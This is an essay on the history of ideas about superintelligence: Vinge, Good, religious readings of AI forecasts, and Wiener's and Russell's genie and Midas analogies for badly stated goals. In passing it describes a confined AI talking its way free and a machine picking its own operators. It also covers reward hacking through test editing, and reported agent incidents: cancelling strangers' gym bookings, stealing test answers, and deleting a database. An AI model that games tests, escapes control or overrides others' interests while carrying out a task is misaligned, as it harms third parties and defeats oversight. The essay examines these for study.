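Vernor Vinge came to the subject as both a novelist and a mathematician. In the 1960s he offered a story about a superintelligent character to Campbell, by then the editor of *Analog*. Campbell rejected it with the note "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay on the singularity, Vinge argued that everyone would soon face the novelist's problem, because nobody can foresee what happens after minds greater than ours take charge.

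The essay quotes Good's argument directly, so his influence is certain too. Vinge thought Good had overlooked the argument's most disturbing consequence: such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He didn't think people could keep it locked up either. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

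Vinge's conclusion that the future becomes unpredictable is too broad. Someone playing a much stronger chess player can't predict their opponent's moves but can predict that they will lose. If we knew a superintelligence's goal, we might likewise predict that it would succeed, even if we couldn't predict how. Vinge could reply that we wouldn't know the goal.

### What was new

In some of the old stories, people made minds or something like them. But a demon may have been speaking through the brazen heads, and the man Rava made couldn't speak. Bernal, Turing and Good expected people to produce a greater mind through ordinary research, and Good discussed the budget for it.

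Self-improvement has fewer precedents. Aquinas's angels cannot make themselves cleverer, and Bonnet's apes rise only because God has arranged it. The nearest case is the Buddha, who gained his knowledge by his own effort. But the early texts don't say that each gain made the next one easier, which Good's intelligence explosion requires.

The third new element was a date based on engineering. Prophets had often dated the end of the world, but from scripture or revelation. Butler wrote vaguely of "the course of ages", and Turing allowed a thousand years. In 1958 Good compared the number of neurons in the brain with the likely speed and cost of electronic parts, and guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1988. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000.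 In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Dates this close gave people a reason to prepare, whether or not the dates were right. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study what such machines would mean, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He had already rejected the simplest safeguard, switching off the power. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs.

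## Is the expectation of superintelligence religious?

Good and Vinge argued from what machines might do, not from revelation, but many writers think that people accept their conclusion for religious reasons. The weak form of this secularisation thesis is that predictions about AI and prophecies about the end of the world have similar plots, which few people would dispute. The strong form is that the predictions appeal to so many people because Christianity taught Europeans and Americans that history has a goal, that the end is near and that the saved will live for ever. Many of them stopped believing in God but went on expecting these things, and superintelligence now seems to offer them. If the strong form is right, it explains why forecasts about computers so often end in immortality, which Good's argument doesn't explain.

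### Moravec and Kurzweil

Geraci made the most detailed case for the thesis, drawing mainly on two writers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Ray Kurzweil, who invented a reading machine for blind people, popularised Moravec's ideas in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil treats this as one case of a "law of accelerating returns", the claim that orderly systems, including human culture, improve exponentially. He expects the singularity in 2045.

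Moravec and Kurzweil think people can keep up with the machines only by joining them. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain one thin layer at a time, simulates each layer on a computer and removes the original tissue, until the whole mind is running on the machine. This is called *uploading*. Both men think the patient survives, because they take a person to be a pattern of information and a copy of the pattern to be as good as the original.

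The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked in the title of a 2012 paper whether such "software immortals" are a matter of science or faith. Engineers might show that a copy talks and remembers like the patient, but no experiment could show that it *is* the patient. A computer could also run two copies at once, which would soon have different experiences. They couldn't both be the same person, and nothing in the pattern would make one of them the patient rather than the other. Moravec and Kurzweil could reply, as some philosophers do, that what matters in survival is that someone has your memories and character, even if that someone isn't strictly you. People can argue about this philosophical position and hold it without faith, but it isn't a result of computer science.

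*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares the two men's books with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation.

| Feature | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Evil forces oppose God | The mind is valuable, and the body holds it back |
| Alienation | Good people suffer, and sin taints everyone | People learn slowly and forget quickly, and death is a "wanton loss of knowledge and function" (Moravec) |
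| A new world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Minds live in cyberspace and spread through the universe, turning "dumb" matter into intelligence (Kurzweil) |
| Purified bodies | The saved receive glorious, angelic bodies | Uploaded minds use robot bodies at first, but later "a virtual body will do just fine" (Kurzweil) |
| Resurrection | God raises the dead | Computers simulate dead people so precisely that they live again |
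| Certainty | God has planned it all | Evolution and technical progress make it inevitable |

Resurrection is the most striking match, because nobody needs to bring back the dead to forecast faster computers. The match in the first row is weaker, because the ancient writers divided the world between good and evil, whereas Moravec divides it between mind and body, an idea that comes more from Plato than from Revelation. Moravec also hopes eventually to do without a body, rather than to have a better one as Paul hoped.

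Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian ideas around their authors. Nearly all these authors reject the biblical God, but Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. Geraci compares this with Japan, where he finds that Buddhism and Shinto have affected how people write about robots and receive them. The comparison suggests that a country's religion makes some difference, but Japan and the United States also differ in many other ways.

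The only influence on Moravec that Geraci names is science fiction, not religion. In an article for CenSAMM, he writes that Arthur C. Clarke and other science-fiction writers influenced Moravec, who first published his argument in the magazine *Analog* in 1978. Clarke greatly admired Olaf Stapledon, who invented the Great Brains. Christian hopes could have reached Moravec through such fiction, but so could popular ideas about evolution. Moravec himself presents the change from biological to digital life as a natural result of Darwinian evolution.

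### Noble, the cosmists and Teilhard

Other writers give the expectation much older origins. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traces the modern faith in machines to a kind of Christianity that, in The New Atlantis's summary, saw technology as a way to reverse the effects of the Fall. An important figure in this history is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (Ali, 2019) cites Noble's finding that Christopher Columbus shared Joachim's views and hoped to liberate Jerusalem.

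Historians can connect Joachim to an explorer, but his connection to AI is much looser. Ali cites one writer who hears "echoes" of Joachim in the title of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and another who finds the age of the Spirit in talk of an information age. These resemblances don't show that Kurzweil had read Joachim or anyone who followed him.

Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, inspired the movement known as Russian cosmism. He taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all the dead and settle them on other planets. His plan is closer to Moravec's simulated resurrections than to anything in Good or Vinge. Rushkoff (2018), in *The Anti-Human Religion of Silicon Valley*, asserts that "an esoteric Russian religion" reached the technology industry through American and Soviet scientists and spiritualists who met in the 1980s to help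 prevent nuclear war. But Moravec had already written about uploading in 1978, so he can't have got it from those meetings. Cosmism certainly had a small influence on Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and who took the movement's name for *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, thought that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness. He believed that people and their technology were forming a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth, and that history would end at the Omega Point, where all minds unite with each other and with God. Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* shows that this future was not entirely friendly to people. Teilhard wrote that it required the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind", and compared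 the arrival of whatever came next to a tumour that pushes humanity aside.

Teilhard's influence is the best documented of the three. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, wrote the introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's main book. The journalist Robert Wright draws openly on Teilhard in *The God Test* (2026). According to the publisher, Simon & Schuster, Wright argues that evolutionary dynamics like those that produced intelligent life now drive AI forward, and that the test is whether people have the political, moral and even spiritual resources to guide it. The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?* adds that Wright sees AGI as an outcome of evolution, possibly the last one.

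Wright first wrote about AI in the 1980s, but Teilhard influenced him only later. Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026) reports that Wright was rather dismissive of Teilhard's vision of humanity as a "giant organic brotherly-love blob" until meditation made him more sympathetic. So Teilhard helped Wright interpret AI, but probably didn't make him expect it. According to Undark (2026), Wright also points out that Teilhard did not foresee AIs that outdo individual human brains. Teilhard imagined human brains linked by technology, which is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to the machine that Good described.

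### Prophets, salvation and apocalypse

In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Brickell recounts an Aeon essay in which Beth Singler describes AI enthusiasts who laughed at the idea that religion might be useful for thinking about technology, although their own talk was full of "prophets", "salvation" and "the apocalypse". Singler tells Brickell that such people associate religion with irrational ritual and think of AI as pure reason without a body, so the two seem like opposites. She thinks this stops them from noticing the collective and physical aspects of their own behaviour.

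The vocabulary shows that religious ideas come easily to these people, but it's weak evidence about why they expect superintelligence. Someone can call a colleague a prophet as a joke, or because no other word is as short.

Labowe-Stoll makes a much stronger claim in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, calling the religious origin of AI "a provable historical genealogy". Some of the evidence is good. George Boole, whose algebra underlies digital computing, was intensely religious and thought his mathematics would reveal the mind of God. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told developers in 2024 that he prays to be on God's side. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, reportedly led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" and burned an effigy of unaligned AI.

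Two of the other examples don't support the claim. Labowe-Stoll quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, as saying that AI is "about creating God". Mensch was criticising the way other people talk, and told the New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI because he was a strong atheist. Labowe-Stoll also says that Turing did not reject the "theological objection" to thinking machines, that God gives souls only to people. In the 1950 paper, Turing wrote that he was "unable to accept any part of this" and then showed that the objection failed even in theological terms. His remark that worried readers might find consolation in the transmigration of souls was a joke about a different objection.

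Some people in the industry use Christian doctrine openly. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) describes lectures by the investor Peter Thiel, who reinterprets the Antichrist as a force that blocks the way to a transhumanist heaven on earth. The secularisation thesis is about people who don't know that their beliefs are religious, so Thiel is not an example of it.

### The thesis and present expectations

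The most common version of the thesis in 2026 matches AI beliefs with Christian doctrines. In Religion News Service's *Is a Secular Religion Propelling the AI Race?* (2026), Torres compares the singularity with the Rapture, when many evangelicals expect Christ to take believers up to heaven, and visions of AI catastrophe with the Last Judgement. Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, corresponds to the resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, tells the same reporter that this religion is more influential than most others in the world. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) calls the beliefs cult-like and says they concern "omniscient and omnipotent" beings. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires neither omniscience nor omnipotence, so part of the resemblance to religion comes from Maréchal's description.

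Three features of apocalyptic belief do fit the expectation of superintelligence. The first is the belief that the end is near. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction this decade above ten per cent. Labowe-Stoll compares such fears with Pascal's wager, because even a tiny chance of extinction is supposed to outweigh present harms. Hubinger's estimate may be wrong, but ten per cent is not tiny, and people buy insurance against far less likely disasters.

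Optimists expect a complete transformation, which is the second feature. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, notes that Altman has announced an "intelligence age" and that the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto uses the phrase "we believe" the way a creed does.

The third is a small group who know what is coming and can save the rest. Thelot gives this role to the AI researcher, as the one person able to solve the alignment problem, and asks who else gets saved. Uploading your mind or leaving the planet would be open only to people who could afford it. But experts on any danger know things most people don't, so a group isn't religious just because its members are informed and alarmed.

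The comparison with religion fits badly in several places, beginning with uploading. Most of Geraci's best parallels depend on it, but Good's five steps don't include it. Someone can expect superintelligence without expecting a new body or the return of the dead. Geraci wrote in 2018 that Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. Since then machines have come much closer to what Moravec predicted, but nobody has uploaded a person, so the religious-looking half of his vision has turned out to be separable from the other half.

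Forecasts of superintelligence usually have no judge either. In Revelation, God judges the dead by what they have done, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who had warned about it along with everyone else. An exception is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical AI that punishes those who didn't help to build it. In The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein calls this "AI hell" and says it comes with a need to convert every unbeliever. He is right about the basilisk, but forecasts of superintelligence don't depend on it.

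Many people who fear AI expect a catastrophe with no salvation afterwards. Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, argues that extinction differs from an apocalypse because it ends the moral order of the universe instead of completing it, and leaves nobody to care about anything. An extract in ThePrint describes disaster films as eschatological rather than apocalyptic, because they show an end without the new world that believers expect to follow.

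Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, replies that prophets of destruction also promise salvation, and that their fear hides a faith in technology. That is true of people who think an aligned superintelligence would bring paradise and an unaligned one extinction, since both outcomes depend on the same enormous power. But it isn't true of someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence.

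Another test is whether believers say what would prove them wrong. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil gave dates, which anyone can check, although some preachers have done the same. Kurzweil also charts processing power, and Geraci concedes that measured progress is a more promising basis for a forecast than a vision in the night, even if charts can't predict surprises or shortages of materials. Probabilities are harder to test. If people are still here in 2030, that won't show that a ten per cent estimate of the chance of extinction by then was too high. Forecasters who want their claims to be testable have to predict nearer events too, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year.

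Finally, many of the people who give these warnings want to stop what they predict. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the National Catholic Reporter that he was trying to wake people up so that they would press politicians to act. In the ancient apocalypses, God has fixed the outcome, so political pressure could not change it. A defender of the thesis might compare Hinton with Jonah, who warned Nineveh that it would fall in forty days, after which the people repented and God spared the city. But that is no longer a comparison with apocalypticism, and it would apply to anyone who gives a warning and hopes people will listen.

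Moynihan's better reply is that Christians also disagreed about whether to hurry. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a group of medieval radicals, tried to become divine at once by rejecting every moral rule. Moynihan sees the same division between people who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up. He doesn't claim that either side got its position from these Christians.

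The sociologist James Hughes sorted such reactions in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), using categories from Christian theology. Premillennialists expect catastrophe before Christ's thousand-year kingdom. Postmillennialists expect people to build the kingdom gradually before Christ returns, and amillennialists don't expect a literal kingdom on earth. Someone who fears a sudden intelligence explosion resembles a premillennialist, and someone who expects steady progress towards abundance resembles a postmillennialist. Hughes warned that millennial thinking can make people too hopeful, too gloomy or too passive, but he also thought its energy could push slow institutions to deal with real dangers. His typology is therefore useful even to someone who takes the risk from AI seriously, because it describes mistakes people can make about a real danger.

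### Race and empire

Ali accepts most of Geraci's parallels but thinks Geraci left out race. In the works he consulted, Ali found only two references to it. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks who "we" are. Ali describes the people who hold these beliefs about AI as overwhelmingly white, male and Western. As an example, he cites a 2017 magazine feature on "Earth's Guardians", whose photograph showed six people, all white Europeans.

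Ali also argues that Christian apocalypticism identified enemies as well as offering hope. Joachim identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem, as an Antichrist, and Ali thinks Europeans came to define themselves largely through hostility to Islam. In colonial times, they ranked themselves as human and other peoples as less than human. Now that those peoples are challenging this ranking, Ali suggests, transhumanism replaces it with one in which white Westerners are more than human and everyone else is merely human. He calls this pattern *algorithmic racism* because each version repeats the previous one in a new form.

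Ali's evidence shows who was talking about AI risk more clearly than it shows why. He says that white anxiety contributes to transhumanism but isn't its only cause, which is reasonable but makes the claim hard to test. Ali offers no evidence that interest in transhumanism rises when white people feel threatened, which would support the claim. He also says that people should look at AI apocalypticism through politics and not through philosophy, theology or science. That approach can help people examine who benefits from a warning, but not whether the warning is true. Anyone who claims to speak for humanity about its future still needs to answer his question about "we".

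### What counts as religious?

A warning about a real asteroid would fit much of Thelot's six-stage scheme, as would most forecasts of very large change. Moynihan notes that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics in much the same way. To find a specifically religious element, we need to look for features we would not expect a real upheaval to have, such as the return of the dead in Moravec's account.

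The answer also depends on how religion is defined. If religion requires belief in supernatural beings, then most people who expect superintelligence are not religious in expecting it. Geraci instead follows the historian David Chidester, who counts as religion any attempt by people to work out their own place by comparing themselves with the superhuman and the subhuman. By that standard, any serious discussion of superintelligence is religious, even one that concludes superintelligence is impossible, so the thesis is true but has almost no implications.

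Van Geuns objects to using "secular religion" as an accusation, because it implies that proper science has nothing religious about it. She cites Francis Galton, who in 1904 wanted eugenics to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Galton openly wanted science to take over religion's authority, and eugenics was normal science at the time. Van Geuns thinks the useful question is what people are asked to leave behind in such a takeover. In Altman's account, everything that earlier generations built becomes "scaffolding" for machine intelligence.

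Two German philosophers had a similar argument about progress. Karl Löwith claimed in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was a secular form of Christian eschatology, and therefore not a legitimate idea of its own. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress because the apocalypse did not come. In his account, as they waited, they began to see history as something they made themselves through their own discoveries. But Christianity had also taught them to ask what the purpose of history was, and they extended the idea of progress to answer that question too.

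Moynihan applies this to AI, which is more precise than calling the whole expectation religious. An engineer who predicts that machines will design better machines is making an ordinary claim about progress, even if it is wrong. Someone who expects an aligned superintelligence to find the one best way for everyone to live, and to settle it permanently, is asking a machine to answer a question that Christianity taught people to ask. Moynihan thinks this part of the expectation is a mistake, because people will keep revising what they value as long as they exist. He still thinks AI could cause human extinction.

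## What do Midas, the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice show about AI?

Stories about wishes came into technical writing about machines through a problem with feedback. A driver uses feedback when steering, by seeing where the car is going and correcting its course. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about machines that act before anyone can correct them.

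### Wiener's fairy tales

In a 1949 essay that Vice quotes, Wiener compared learning machines with a genie and warned that it "will not willingly go back in the bottle". *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gave the full argument. It described a program that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen. Wiener concluded that people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had done it. He gave the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the boy nearly drowns. If the boy had needed to look up the spell to stop it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Similarly, a bottle factory running at maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he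 learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

A machine can also pursue the wrong goal. Wiener thought armies might let learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning left out something the country wanted, such as its own survival, the machine might destroy the country in a way that the rules counted as a win. Wiener wrote that before we start a machine we can't interrupt, we had better make certain that we have given it the goal we want, and not just something that looks like it.

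Wiener returned to this in his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), using W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple get hold of a dried paw that grants three wishes, and they ask for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that their son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. They wish him back, hear something knocking at the door in the dark, and use the last wish to send it away. Wiener thought such magic was dangerous because it fulfils wishes literally: "it grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The couple had not said that they wanted the money only if their son lived.

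His other examples fit this description less well. The apprentice wants the water he asks for, but gets into trouble because he has forgotten how to stop the broom. In the *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the jinni, the danger comes from the jinni's decision to kill whoever frees it from its jar, not from a wish. The fisherman survives by tricking it into climbing back in. A badly stated goal, a process that nobody can stop and a hostile mind are separate dangers, and a precaution against one may not protect against the others.

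Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the stories. People usually get what they want by checking each stage against what they hoped for and changing course if needed. If engineers build that feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they will discover a mistake in the goal too late. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab to take control if it headed for a tree. He also thought fail-safe devices were of little use against a danger nobody had recognised yet.

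### The apprentice from Lucian to Disney

The oldest surviving version of the apprentice's story is in *The Lover of Lies*, a second-century AD dialogue by the Greek satirist Lucian. An old man called Eucrates says he once travelled with an Egyptian magician who could dress up a pestle or a broom and have it do the housework. Eucrates overheard the spell and sent the pestle for water. When he couldn't stop it, he chopped it in two, and both halves carried water. The magician came back, turned them into wood again and vanished. Lucian was making fun of people who believe such things, and the man who reports the conversation thinks Eucrates is lying, which makes it awkward to cite the tale as ancient wisdom about technology.

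Goethe's poem of 1797 leaves out the sceptical listener. In *When the flooding cannot be stopped* (De Backer, 2026), someone who once saw the broom as rebellious rereads the poem and decides that the apprentice is the real problem. De Backer quotes the ending, in which the master sends the broom back to its corner and says that only he may call up the spirits. In Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, the master clears the flood with a gesture and nobody gets hurt. De Backer thinks this made the disaster look reversible and the magic attractive, so that viewers "leave wanting the hat".

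He also points out that the apprentice has forgotten the word that stops the broom, whereas AI companies can switch their systems off but have the most to lose by doing so. In the poem the master comes home and stops the broom, but no one will step in like that with AI unless a government does.

### Wishes, owls and objectives

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that grants wishes without having a mind. It contains a small time machine, and the user sets how likely each outcome is to make it reset time. If heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, the odds of a fair coin become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

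Now your mother is trapped in a burning building. You set the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the middle of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. An explosion was improbable, but the pump can make it the likely outcome by favoring distance strongly enough. If a rescue by firefighters was originally a hundred times likelier than the explosion, but the pump is a thousand times more likely to keep the explosion because it carries her further, the explosion becomes ten times likelier than the rescue.

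In Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a user asks a wish-granting machine called the Outcome Pump to get their mother out of a burning building, and an explosion throws her body out. Forbidding explosions doesn't solve the problem, because she might fall from a window and break her neck instead. The pump has a button for users who regret their wish, and it steers away from any future in which they press it, but a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it covers everything the wisher cares about, and that the only safe genie is one that already shares the wisher's values, so the wish doesn't need careful wording.

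Yudkowsky may have reached the same ideas independently of Wiener. A 2013 LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, noted a strong overlap between the 1960 article and the forum's own discussions. The overlap would have been less striking if the forum's members had already been reading Wiener, though one post is weak evidence.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable in which overworked sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise an owl to build their nests and watch for the cat. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The leader answers that finding an egg will be hard enough, and most of the flock flies off to look. The few who stay behind struggle to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

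The fable of the sparrows and the owl is about whether to learn to tame an owl before bringing one home, not about a badly worded wish. The answer seems obvious because every reader knows that owls eat small birds. But an owl is born with its appetite, while an AI gets its goals from the training its makers give it. Engineers have also been able to practise on weaker AI systems since the fable was published in 2014, though it isn't certain that what they learn will carry over to a superhuman one.

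The computer scientist Stuart Russell made Midas the usual name for the problem of badly stated goals. *Human Compatible*, expanding.mind's summary of Russell's 2019 book, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. In the King Midas problem, the objective is wrong and the machine achieves it exactly. Russell wants machines to be unsure what people want, so that they have a reason to ask.

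A small calculation shows why that could work. Suppose a machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan would benefit its owner by 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it would harm the owner by 10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first, and the owner allows only a good plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing from asking. The result assumes that owners can recognise a bad plan, that asking takes little time or effort, and that the machine is trying to do what the owner wants. Meeting that last condition is the hard part of Yudkowsky's problem.

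### How an analogy supports a conclusion

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the best-known account of such reasoning in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Physicists once compared the molecules of a gas with billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called such shared features the *positive analogy*. Billiard balls are coloured and molecules are not, so colour belongs to the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of the features that nobody has checked yet, which make a model useful for research because each one suggests something to look for.

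An example from Raghavan and Schneier illustrates how this applies to Midas. An insurance company's AI agent has to clear a backlog of claims and denies them all. Suppose its written objective is to minimize the number of open claims.

| Feature | Midas | The claims agent | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence about gold | A number to reduce | Positive |
| What it leaves out | Food and drink | The company's duty to pay valid claims | Positive |
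| Result | Everything he touches turns to gold | No claims remain open | Positive |
| Choice of means | None, since the touch affects everything alike | The agent picks one of many ways to empty the queue | Negative |
| Who suffers | Midas himself | Mainly the customers, who never made the wish | Negative |
| When he or the company finds out | At the next meal | Perhaps months later, after complaints | Negative |
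| Does the granter know better? | In Ovid's version, yes | Depends on the system | Neutral |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, he washes the power off in a river | Depends on the records and who can reopen claims | Neutral |

The row about who suffers would look different for modern versions that include Midas's daughter. Nathaniel Hawthorne's nineteenth-century retelling made her famous, but she isn't in Ovid. Ovid's god is sorry that Midas didn't ask for something better, which shows that he understands the wish, but he grants it anyway.

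For Hesse, an analogy can support a prediction only if the features the two cases share help to cause the predicted feature in the familiar case. We can observe that billiard balls bounce because they collide, but Midas goes hungry because a storyteller decided that he would. Wiener argued that rejecting an analogy without proof is as dangerous as asserting one on too little evidence, but he was defending a comparison between living things and machines that copy themselves, both of which scientists can examine.

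The cause has to come from elsewhere, and Russell supplied one in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. If a machine maximises a quantity that depends on only some of the things we care about, it will often push the others to extremes, because it loses nothing by it. The insurance agent might need an hour to assess a claim honestly but only a second to deny it. Its objective gives no weight to paying people what they are owed, so even a small saving of time would favour denial.

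Midas is still a good way to explain this to someone who knows nothing about programming. The story also suggests an experiment in which the company gives the agent a mix of valid and invalid claims and checks whether it denies the valid ones. But the story doesn't show how often real agents would do so, or what would make them do it.

### Do language models take requests literally?

Schneier and Raghavan quote an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, "in the cells of the eggplant". Today's language models usually work out what people mean from very little, so Schneier and Raghavan's claim that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request seems out of date, at least for conversation.

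In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker called the stories of the genie, Midas and the monkey's paw "self-refuting" as pictures of AI. He argued that they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine to be foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rewire brains to be too stupid to understand a simple request.

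The second point is right about a genie that misunderstands. But earlier in the same essay Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is much the same point as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. So a machine could understand a request perfectly and not care about it. Pinker thinks that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, but a machine can only weigh the goals it has. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in a note he added to the 2007 essay in 2024. He complained that people cited the essay as claiming that superintelligences couldn't understand human values, when it was about how much a machine would have to *value* for a wish to be safe.

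Even so, better understanding makes part of the problem easier. If a model can reliably judge whether a plan is what somebody meant, engineers could use its judgement as another system's objective instead of writing a list of conditions. They would still have to train that system to pursue what the person meant, and not merely to get high scores from the model.

Training is still literal, because the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior scores well, whether or not the designers intended it. If it rewards a coding model each time a program passes its tests, it will also reward the model for editing the tests so that the program passes. The finished model may understand exactly what a programmer means by "make this pass" and edit the tests anyway, because that worked in training. Midas is a closer comparison for training than for a conversation with a chatbot, since the designers wrote their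 wish as a score and the algorithm applied it as written.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh treats the wish as a prompt, whereas Russell treats it as the AI's objective. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an extract from the book *God AI*, considers a poorly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced AI to disaster. A careless prompt is less dangerous than a careless training objective, provided that the training went well, because the prompt goes to a model that has already learned to interpret people.

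According to The Point's *Build God, then we'll talk* (2026), a review of the book, Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime, and takes the risk of extinction seriously. Walsh also offers an analogy for the opposite view. Bees are intelligent in their way, but nobody imagines that they could create something smarter than a bee, so there seems little reason to think people could create something smarter than themselves. Hesse's test shows that the analogy lacks a relevant similarity, since people design machines and bees don't. That difference explains why bees can't do it, so there is no need for a general rule that minds can't surpass themselves.

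### What the agents did

Raghavan and Schneier say that in all three of their incidents the AI completed its task in a way its controllers didn't intend. The gym booking is the clearest case. The user wanted a place in a full class and got one, so the agent can hardly have misread the request. But it gave little or no weight to the people whose reservations it cancelled. Unlike Midas's wish, the request harmed strangers rather than the person who made it.

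The OpenAI model that stole the answers to a hacking test comes closer to the old pattern, since it got the answers but defeated the purpose of the test. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off because the test was about hacking, so the incident is weak evidence of how the model would behave with them on. The deleted database hardly fits the pattern, because the agent wasn't taking an instruction too literally. It wiped the data while trying to fix a snag, which looks more like the apprentice taking an axe to the broom.

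In their earlier essay, Schneier and Raghavan distinguish "Dionysus" genies, which misread a request, from "golem" genies, which read it correctly but carry it out with no regard for anything else. A Dionysus genie sent for coffee might buy a plantation. A golem genie asked for a concert ticket might pose as millions of buyers to improve your chances. The essay proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure both kinds of behaviour, but reports no results. Testers would put agents in a sealed copy of a real system, offer them tempting shortcuts, and grade them on their worst conduct, giving more weight to more harmful failures. They would also have to check that each agent did the job, because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

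EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that the powers people give an unwatched agent are more of a problem than the request. People don't give someone they send out for coffee their bank login and the right to do whatever is necessary. The blogger had spent a month rebuilding a website with an AI model that had to propose the smallest reasonable fix and wait for approval. The blogger would rather measure whether agents ask before taking a consequential step, which is close to Wiener's handle in the car. The blogger also accuses Schneier and Raghavan of relying only on clearer requests and better alignment. This is unfair, because they want to test the same model under different restrictions to see which work.

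So people do hand over control without enough testing, which Pinker thought too idiotic to be plausible, though none of these agents had anything like control of the universe. The Midas story is still right that a powerful agent may fill the gaps in a request with something people would have ruled out if they had thought of it. But we can't learn from the story why an agent does this. The gym agent may have known that the other members would object and not cared. It may have lost track of them over a long series of steps, or failed to realise that it was removing real people's bookings. The agent's logs would be a better place to look for the reason. Better training might fix an agent that didn't care, while tighter permissions could prevent the harm in all three cases.

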